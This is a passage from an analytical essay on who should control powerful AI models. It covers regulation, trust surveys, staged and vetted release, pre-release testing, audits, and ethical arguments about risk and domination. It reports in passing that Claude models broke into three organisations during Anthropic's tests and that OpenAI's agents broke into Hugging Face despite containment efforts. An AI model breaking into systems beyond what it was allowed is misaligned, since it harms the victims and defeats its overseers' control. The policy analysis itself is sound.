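| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety plan and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Information and access for evaluators, and measures to reduce serious risks | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and removal from the EU market |
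| US export controls | An end to foreign access, if the government so orders | Civil and criminal penalties |

Six companies signed the White House accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". An outside auditor could still find things a company missed, but the accord gives the public no remedy if a company chooses a friendly auditor or ignores a hostile one.

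The state laws have legal force but small penalties. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. California's law also requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require an outside audit. And a company can report only what it knows. Anthropic was unaware of the April break-ins, so no deadline would have made it disclose them before July.

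The EU has much greater powers on paper. It can fine a developer up to three per cent of its revenue, which for Anthropic would be nearly $2 billion, and European officials can demand access to a model to test it themselves. They have held these powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they will use them. They can also order the developer of an open model to withdraw it, though that would not remove existing copies.

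Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not done so, according to The Next Web. Anthropic did ask Claude to review the August report, with access to internal documents and messages. Claude judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published the criticism. Publishing it was unusually frank, but Anthropic had trained the reviewer and decided both what it could see and what to publish. The company also plans to have METR review the July incidents, which would be a better check because METR can refuse to endorse what it finds.

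### What surveys of trust can show

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024. Of those surveyed, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

Pew has also asked about trust more broadly. In September 2025, 17% of about 3,400 adults said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". In 2023 and 2024, Pew asked more than 36,000 adults whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one can't be too careful in dealing with people, and 34% chose the first answer.

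All of these surveys predate the incidents of 2026 and cover only the United States, and their percentages can't be compared directly because the questions differed. But they suggest that many Americans distrust the companies, the government and one another, which gives little support to the claim that the public wants AI taken from companies and given to everybody.

Low trust doesn't show that an institution is untrustworthy. People surveyed in August 2024 could not inspect an AI lab, and many were probably judging large companies in general or worrying about their jobs. Amodei calls the public's hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and says that the companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. This disappointment is little evidence of whether the companies' model weights are secure.

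Public trust can even fall when a company corrects a failure. Anthropic's filters were off for 50,000 contractors for eleven months, and no survey could have reflected this because the public did not know. The company then found the gap, fixed it and told the public. A poll taken the following week might well have shown less trust in Anthropic than one taken while the filters were still off.

Distrust of institutions doesn't show that the public would do better, because that depends on what the most dangerous users of an open model would do and how well everyone else could stop them. Someone who thinks poorly of Anthropic can still prefer that Anthropic, rather than anyone with a rented server, control a model that can hack real companies.

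## Which arrangements would ask for less trust in anyone?

A developer has options besides publishing a model's weights immediately or withholding them permanently. It can wait, give some people access before others, or let an outside body test the model first. These arrangements mostly move trust from one party to another, though some also reduce how much trust people need to place in anyone.

### Releasing in stages

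OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In February 2019 it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, while researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. In November OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

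But two graduate students at Brown University had already published a similar model in August, so withholding GPT-2 for the last three months protected almost nobody. GPT-2 probably wasn't very dangerous anyway, and its history can't show whether a delayed release would contain a dangerous model.

GLM-5.3 is a better test. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become so capable at hacking. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai planned to use that time to assess the model's security and strengthen its safeguards. The company gave selected partners early access and reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Other customers could already use the model through Z.ai's service, where the company could screen their requests.

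Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took this as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated in managing risk. But three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably make cyber threats grow significantly faster, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

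Two weeks was very little time for repairs. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported that, at the announcement, Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the more than 2,400 flaws it said its models had found. It kept most of the rest secret while it notified the projects. Many of these flaws were probably still unrepaired when the weights came out, and anyone who downloaded the weights could use the same model to search the same projects for flaws.

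The weights appeared on 25 August according to noze, though other reports give 28 August. By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash more than 441,000 times. Z.ai left the results of its safety review out of the model card, so outsiders can't tell whether the review changed anything. The licence requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they use the full model commercially. This requirement may influence large cloud companies but not criminals, who would ignore it.

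Under staged release, the public still has to trust the developer to look for the right dangers, to wait long enough, and to cancel the release if the tests go badly. Publishing the results would let others check the first two. Z.ai released the model on schedule, so no one can yet judge from its conduct whether it would cancel a release after bad results.

### Access for vetted defenders

Vetted access can last much longer than a short delay. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for organisations that want its models with fewer restrictions on security work. The companies decide whom to admit. In June the US government also took part by deciding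 which American organisations could regain access to Mythos 5 after the government's export control order.

Admitting fewer people lowers the risk even if the vetting is poor. In the earlier invented example, the yearly chance of at least one disaster was 63% with a million users, and it would be about 0.1% with 1,000. The comparison overstates the benefit, because vetting selects people with unusual skill, who are more capable of causing a disaster. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks had passed the checks for work in an army laboratory.

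Choosing defenders fairly is harder. A company may overlook volunteers and small security teams, and may be reluctant to admit a competitor or a critic. Published criteria and a right of appeal to an independent panel would make favouritism harder, though applicants would then have to trust the panel.

### Using the lead to make repairs

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member, calls the time before a dangerous AI ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". The cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls quickly, so permanently preventing its spread would require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner would rather treat the first model with a dangerous ability as a warning and use the following months to prepare for everyone to have it.

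*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts these preparations by when they take effect. Some *avoid* a harmful use, for example by making it illegal or harder to attempt, some *defend* against it so that an attempt does less damage, and some *remedy* the damage afterwards. For an attack on a hospital's computers, the three kinds could be, in order, tracking down the attackers' suppliers, separating the hospital's networks, and keeping backups.

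AISI treats the lag of open models as a buffer too. According to The Decoder, it thinks defenders with the strongest closed systems can act before the same abilities become freely available. They have enough time only if repairs reach the affected systems before open models catch up. If, for example, open models trail the frontier by five months and a repair takes eight months to reach the affected systems, those systems are exposed for three months after the open models catch up.

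Not every system is exposed for all three months, because many get the repair earlier. If repairs spread at a steady rate over *R* months and the open model arrives after *L* months, a share (*R* − *L*)/*R* of systems is still unrepaired when it arrives. Those systems wait another (*R* − *L*)/2 months on average. The average exposure across all systems is therefore

(*R* − *L*)² ÷ 2*R*

| Case | Unrepaired when the open model arrives | Last repair after its arrival | Average exposure per system |
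|---|---|---|---|
| No lead, repairs take 8 months | 100% | 8 months | 4.0 months |
| Five-month lead, repairs take 8 months | 38% | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| The same, with release delayed two more weeks | 31% | 2.5 months | 0.4 months |
| Five-month lead, repairs take 7 months | 29% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| Five-month lead, but defenders get the model two months late | 63% | 5 months | 1.6 months |

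So even a lead that is too short can remove most of the exposure, in this case 86%. But that average doesn't show who remains exposed. The last systems to be repaired often belong to hospitals and small firms with old equipment, and attackers can look for them.

The table also suggests putting effort into faster repairs, because cutting a month from them lowers exposure more than a two-week delay does and doesn't require every open developer to cooperate. In the last row, the leading company keeps a new ability to itself for two months while rivals continue to catch up, which nearly triples the average exposure.

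Protection against biological attacks takes years to put in place, so governments would have to start work on it long before a dangerous open model was in sight.

### Protection that needs no controller

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that society favour protective technologies all the time instead of waiting for a warning. He called this "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. He prefers protection that does not need a central body to decide who is good and who is bad. His examples include cleaner indoor air, software that people can mathematically prove correct, and cryptography that lets someone prove a fact about themselves without revealing their identity.

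These technologies reduce the total amount of trust people need. The owner of a school can install an air filter without anyone's permission, and doing so gives nobody power over the pupils. The filter leaves a bad official much less to abuse than a surveillance system or a restricted model would.

But someone has to pay for it, and private buyers will install too few filters because a filter partly protects people outside the building, who contribute nothing. If a government makes up the difference, officials decide which protections to fund. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive, as with models that find software flaws. Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" may include some for which no affordable defence exists. Bostrom recommended favouring protective technologies long before Buterin did, but he doesn't think this would be enough against every black ball.

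In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin conceded that if superhuman AI could arrive within a few years, building defences might take too long, and society might also need a way to slow down. He suggested that the chips in large data centres should run only with weekly authorisation from three international bodies. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. They would have to authorise all the chips or none, so they couldn't favour one company or country. This rule limits the trust the bodies would need, but people would still have to trust them not to stop everyone's work without good reason.

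### Tests before release

According to Quartz (2026), Amodei wants testing before release to be mandatory, but would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. He presents the tests as a way to find out how dangerous open models are, without assuming the answer.

Evaluators would have to test an open model both as the developer plans to publish it and after retraining it as an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model stayed below a set level of danger, the developer could publish it. Otherwise, the developer would have to wait until it had removed the dangerous ability or society had better defences.

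CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from a European think tank, proposes a similar tiered system, in which developers may open a model further as they produce better evidence of safety. CFG would have public institutes such as AISI develop the thresholds and test methods. Currently, one company can publish a model with almost no testing even if another would consider it too dangerous to open. CFG also warns that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss this.

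Whoever sets the threshold gains a lot of control. Suppose a government had set it at the hacking ability of Mythos Preview in April 2026. GLM-5.3 reached about that level in August, so the rule would have blocked it and soon every leading open model after it. A temporary condition would become a permanent restriction unless someone raised the threshold as defences improved, and companies that sell closed models would have reason to oppose raising it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers Anthropic's cybersecurity worries credible but objects that restricted access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced tools from sophisticated attackers.

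A law could limit this control by stating the thresholds in advance, giving the decision to a majority of several independent evaluators, and letting the developer publish if the evaluators gave no reasons against it by a deadline. Some tests must stay secret, since a detailed biology exam could help an attacker. The public would have to trust those results, but evaluators from several countries could check them by repeating each other's tests.

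Foreign developers are a harder problem. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before the planned release of its weights, and British and American evaluators used that service for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. This let them test a Chinese model before its weights were out, but they couldn't retrain it without the weights and had no power to stop the release. CAISI didn't finish its assessment of GLM-5.2 until 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights.

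Governments could put pressure on a foreign developer by barring domestic companies from hosting or buying its model until it is tested. This may work on a developer that wants foreign business, but it won't keep the weights from criminals. Amodei himself makes this argument against an American ban on Chinese models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him as saying that bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Only China can compel Moonshot and Z.ai to wait, so a test that binds all the leading developers would need Beijing's agreement. Still, Z.ai's delay shows that a Chinese company may accept a short wait without a foreign government forcing it to.

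### What governments now require

The EU AI Act exempts developers who publish general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from most of the technical documentation that closed developers must prepare. They must still follow copyright rules and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

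By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the line after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) = 16 trillion tokens

GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion parameters and would cross the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens, or somewhat sooner because later training also counts. Many recent large models were trained on a number of tokens between these two figures. The presumption could therefore cover K3 and miss GLM-5.3, although GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking. The European Commission can also put a model in the class for other reasons, including its abilities, but that requires an official's judgement. Both models may fail to qualify for the exemption anyway, because the Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly and their licences put conditions on large hosting companies.

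American policy has been more permissive. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to collect evidence on their risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to publish open models.

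K3 prompted discussion of stronger measures. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing The New York Times, reports that senior officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, but backed off after technology companies objected. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes a quieter alternative of purchasing rules, security warnings and public pressure on American users. It would be hard to hold anyone accountable for such pressure, because companies can challenge a published rule in court but not a hint to avoid a product.

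In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models before release. At a closed meeting on 4 August, the White House told AI companies that the programme would exclude Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that American open-weight models were also exempt, though the government might review them later if their abilities increased sharply. The programme therefore covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

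Nobody can recall published weights, so open models would seem to need closer review, yet they are exempt. The White House may have reasoned that a voluntary American programme could do little about Chinese developers, but that doesn't explain why it exempted American ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The White House also planned to keep the framework private, so the public can't see how it chooses and judges models.

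The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reported in early September that the Open-Source AI Leadership Act had moved forward in Congress. The bill would encourage the use of American open models and require regular public announcements about risks from models made by foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit, because an American model with the same dangerous ability would be just as useful to an attacker. Warnings could still help buyers if they were based on published tests.

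A separate Senate draft would go much further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would let the federal government stop releases, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. No House AI bill had reached the floor by mid-September, and the Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that it was still unclear what the new majority would do about AI.

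### Public computing power and independent audits

If some models stay closed, outsiders need other ways to check the companies that hold them. One way is to give researchers enough computing power to do serious work without those companies' help. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 accelerators with 96 gigabytes of memory each. K3's weights would fit on 17 of them, so the machine could hold about 320 copies. Researchers could use it to repeat experiments on open models, search public software for flaws and train small models from scratch, though the largest companies have far more computing power.

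Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, a model published in 2025 with its weights, training code and data recipe. It was well behind the most capable models, but outsiders can study how it was made, which few commercial developers allow. Public machines also give scientists who criticise AI companies somewhere else to work. Those scientists would depend on the body that allocates computing time, so it matters that their peers, rather than the ministry that pays for the machine, judge applications.

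Outsiders need an audit to look inside a closed model or its developer, since a public computer doesn't give them that access. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House proposal that would require large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the safety rules later became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have independent organisations review developers.

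Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractors' platforms for long enough that auditors who came every six months would have visited at least once during that time. They could have found the gap by checking whether the filters were running everywhere, but only if they knew the platforms existed. Auditors therefore need access to systems and staff as well as to the documents a company selects.

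If a company hires its own auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire someone else next time. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning auditors and collecting the audit fees. The public would then have to trust the regulator to assign auditors fairly, but could check this more easily if auditors had to publish their findings.

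## Is the disagreement about facts or about values?

Evaluators and auditors can find out what a model can do and how the company that holds it behaves. Two people who accept all their findings may still disagree about publishing the weights, because one is more afraid of a pandemic and the other of a permanent dictatorship. If they put rough numbers on the two fears, they can see how much of their disagreement better evidence could resolve.

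### A model with two dangers

Suppose that open release and restriction each carry a yearly chance of a catastrophe from misuse by scattered users and a yearly chance of a lasting concentration of power. Open release makes the catastrophe more likely because at least one of many users may succeed in causing it. Restriction makes a lasting concentration of power more likely because a few people would have abilities they could use to take control. The figures below are invented.

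| | Open release | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe from misuse | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance of lasting concentration of power | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Total, if the two are equally bad | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Total, if lasting concentration is twice as bad | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Restriction lowers the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points but raises the chance of a lasting concentration of power by 0.2 points. Restriction is therefore safer if the two outcomes are equally bad, while openness is safer if lasting concentration is twice as bad. The policies tie when concentration is 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 times as bad.

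The four percentages depend on evidence, while the weight is mostly a value judgement. One person may count entrenched power double because she expects it to last for centuries, and she might change her mind if she learned more about how dictatorships end. Another may count it double because he values liberty above almost everything else, and that evidence probably wouldn't change his mind.

The evidence also determines how much the weight matters. If the chance of a misuse catastrophe under open release were 1% instead of 0.5%, only people who consider lasting concentration more than four times as bad as a misuse catastrophe would favor openness. If the chance were 0.3%, anyone who considers concentration more than half as bad would favor it.

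Nobody can measure these percentages by waiting, because 20 years without a catastrophe would be likely at either 0.5% or 0.2% a year. People have to estimate them from laboratory trials, hacking tests and history, and disagreements about these estimates can last as long as disagreements about values.

The model's biggest omission is the benefits of access. Suppose each catastrophe were as bad as 100 million deaths. With equal weights, restriction's advantage of 0.1 percentage points would be worth 100,000 lives a year. Openness would still be the better policy if its benefits in medicine, education, security and independence were worth more than that. The model also treats the two dangers as separate, although a terrible attack could lead a frightened public to accept emergency powers that a government never gives up. It includes only two policies, whereas a developer can delay a release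 or open some models and not others.

### Irreversible on both sides

When people can't agree on the odds, they often default to keeping their options open. This seems to favour restriction, because a developer who withholds a model can still publish it later, but can't withdraw it once it is published.

But only those who hold the weights can choose to publish them later. If a company or a government used the period of restriction to become too powerful to challenge, nobody could force it to publish, and the public would have lost its options too. Past dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died, but a ruler with AI systems that obeyed him could have them serve his chosen successor.

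The danger from a published model may fade even though copies of it remain. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals as programmers fix them. A model that helps people make a pathogen stays dangerous until society has protection against that pathogen.

Keeping options open is therefore a good argument for a short delay. While several companies compete, waiting three months gives none of them much chance to seize lasting power, whereas publication is permanent. The same rule is a much weaker argument for indefinite restriction. In the model, a 0.3% yearly chance of lasting concentration of power adds up to about 14% over 50 years, compared with 5% under open release.

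### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle, common in environmental law, has the same difficulty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes its weak forms from its strong ones. He has no objection to the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the strong form, governments must regulate any scientifically plausible danger, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

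Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power avoids nuclear accidents but may burn more coal. A regulator who demands years of tests on a new medicine protects patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it.

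Applied to AI, the strong form would forbid both publishing a model that might help someone start a pandemic and leaving that model with a few companies that might abuse it. Supporters of wide access have also appealed to precaution. Six weeks before Howard published his defence of openness, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, and called for applying the precautionary principle.

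Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give an answer only when people overlook some of the dangers. People worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and they mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Someone who has studied the anthrax letters may think mainly of misuse, and someone who grew up under a dictatorship may think mainly of the state. A defender of precaution could reply that it should apply only to the worst danger. But people would then have to agree on which danger is worst, and the weight in the model represents that judgement.

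The weak form is still useful because, under it, neither side can dismiss the other's fear for lack of proof. Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls.

Some versions of the principle specify who must supply the evidence. The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. A developer who wants to publish a powerful model is proposing something risky, but so is a company that trains one and keeps it private. A government that bans publication is also proposing something, namely to limit what people may do. In July 2026 the open letter's signatories and Amodei each placed the burden on the other side.

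If the standard is complete safety, whoever bears the burden of proof loses, because nobody can prove that no user will ever cause a disaster with a model or that no executive will ever abuse one. As Sunstein observes, the outcome depends on what the party with the burden has to show. A developer can, however, show that a model stayed below a stated level of danger in a particular test, and a government can show which ability led it to intervene.

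In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) explains why scientific proof is the wrong standard here. Scientists put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists, which keeps textbooks reliable. But a decision-maker who ignored every sign of danger short of scientific proof would, he says, be acting irrationally. He imagines checking a revolver and saying that he knows it is unloaded. He would no longer say so if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger.

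Real harm can also be too small for a study to detect. In another of Hansson's examples, a chemical raises the lung cancer rate among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%, causing five extra cases that researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices likewise couldn't rule out a moderate effect.

A practical reason to put much of the burden on developers is that the proponent of an activity is usually best placed to produce information about it, a point Sunstein attributes to the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. Only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. But this reason applies just as much to a company that keeps its model closed, because outsiders can't see how the company uses it internally.

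### Wrongs that don't depend on the odds

Some arguments don't rest on expected harm at all. They hold that a policy can wrong people even if no disaster ever happens.

One such argument for openness is that adults should be free to use general tools. People can buy a computer without proving that they need one or will use it well, and the state punishes those who commit crimes with it. On this view, a ban on downloading a model needs a justification even if most people would use it only for trivial things. The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts part of this. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he calls an increase in people's power to do harmless things "an unalloyed good", but adds that society also has to avoid increasing their power to do harm.

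In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) says that basic liberties must be choices that everyone can make at the same time without destroying one another's liberties. The freedom to run a model that translates letters meets this condition easily, but the freedom to run one that could help start a pandemic probably doesn't, because one person's use could end the lives of many others. The argument from freedom therefore applies to most models but not necessarily to the most dangerous ones.

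Pettit's own theory offers another argument for openness. He belongs to the republican tradition, which he traces to ancient Rome and which is unrelated to the American party. In this tradition, people who are left alone are still unfree if someone *dominates* them, which means having unchecked power to interfere in their basic choices, such as what to say or where to live. A slave is therefore unfree even if the master is kind. Pettit gives the modern example of an employer who could dismiss workers for their political opinions but chooses not to. The workers can speak only because the employer lets them.

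Lazar applies similar ideas to AI. He argues that good results don't fully justify using AI to exercise power over others. It also matters how people exercise that power and who gave them the authority. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Apple and Google decided how contact-tracing apps could work on nearly all smartphones. They chose a design that protected privacy but was less useful to health authorities. Lazar objects to two companies making this choice for everyone, even if they chose well.

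A company with a closed model could fail the same test if it blocked requests, even for good reasons, without giving users an explanation or a way to appeal. Lazar describes the safety rules built into chatbots as partly a way of governing the people who use them, and *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already places users under arbitrary and unaccountable corporate power. On this view, people who depended on Claude Fable 5 for their livelihood had reason to complain even before June 2026, because others could cut them off at will.

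One good reply is that Pettit's remedy for domination is law and popular control, not giving everyone equally powerful tools. If a company had to give reasons, answer to a regulator and accept the decisions of an independent appeals body, it could keep its weights private without having unchecked power. Another is that private individuals can also dominate, as a mugger briefly does, and published weights could give criminals power over people who would otherwise be safe from them.

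Pettit also distinguishes between power that someone already has and power that someone might acquire, and counts only the first as domination. A company's control over its present customers may therefore wrong them now, but a future AI-assisted coup is a danger to weigh by its probability, as with the percentages in the model.

Philosophers disagree about what makes unchecked power wrong and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, about which kinds of domination matter most. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the main wrong is being treated as another person's inferior. As Pettit reads him, Kolodny holds that a powerful person can sometimes undo this wrong by refusing to use or endorse the power. On that view, a company's goodwill could count for more than Pettit allows.

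The main argument for restriction that doesn't rest on expected harm is about consent. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, protested against Google's trials of self-driving cars after one nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His parents complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that a company can wrong people in this way even if no accident follows, because it alone decides how much danger they face, and they can't avoid the danger or contest the decision. Maheshwari and Nyholm call this domination too, so the republican idea that supports openness also supports restriction. A developer who publishes a dangerous model imposes a risk on people worldwide, most of whom have never heard of the model.

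If everyone exposed to a risk had to agree to it, every person would have a veto, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out. Nobody could drive past a pedestrian without the pedestrian's permission. A more workable test is whether the risk was accepted through a fair process and whether the people who bear it also benefit. Some open releases could pass this test, but no existing process covers everyone affected. A parliament, for example, can accept a risk only for its own country's citizens.

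Closed developers also impose risks without consent. The three organisations that Claude models broke into had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests, and nobody has voted on whether to accept the risk of an AI-assisted coup. The consent argument therefore applies to anyone who trains a dangerous model. It is a stronger objection to publishing the weights only if the developer can reduce the danger by keeping them private.

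### Why the same events persuade both sides

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the facts of the case fit different views of who or what was to blame. Supporters of openness blame the company, and could point out that it was closed and lost control of its own systems, while an open model helped the victim. Supporters of restriction blame the technology. They could point out that the agents broke in even though a rich and skilled company was trying to contain them, and ask what would happen if everyone had such agents. If a criminal had directed the agents, some people would have blamed only the criminal.

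Psychologists have found this pattern with older technologies. Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, had supporters and opponents of a technology read the same accounts of breakdowns that stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters tended to notice that the safeguards had worked, while opponents tended to notice that the breakdown had happened at all. Both groups became more confident in their original views.

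Near misses are especially easy to misread. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen then underestimate the danger and take fewer precautions. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, describes the opposite mistake of thinking that a run of near misses makes an accident "overdue". To learn from a near miss, people have to find out whether a safeguard or luck prevented the disaster.

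Trust also affects how people interpret evidence. In a 2004 study of attitudes to genetically modified food in Britain, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that people with firm opinions interpreted good and bad news in line with those opinions, while undecided people gave more weight to the bad news. Anthropic's report on its three break-ins could divide readers in the same way, with those who trust the company seeing honesty and those who don't wondering what else it has failed to find.

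Letting existing trust or distrust shape how one interprets an event isn't always irrational. Someone with good independent evidence that a company is honest should read an ambiguous event more charitably than someone with evidence that it lies. It becomes a mistake when people no longer let any event count against their view.

Broader outlooks on society may also matter. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues studied Americans' opinions of nanotechnology, which most participants knew little about. After reading the same balanced information, people with individualist outlooks saw more benefit in the technology and people with egalitarian outlooks saw more risk, so their opinions moved apart. People may also pick up fears from those around them. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) argues that cultures worry about different risks largely because of social influence.

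These findings are limited because they come from research on nuclear power, food and nanotechnology, and mostly from members of the public rather than people who study AI professionally. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that cultural outlooks explained only a small part of the differences in how people perceive risks. They may explain even less about open weights, where the two sides don't follow the usual political lines. Howard opposes restriction because he fears an elite that controls everyone else, and David Sacks, who worked for a Republican White House, opposes it for much the same reason.
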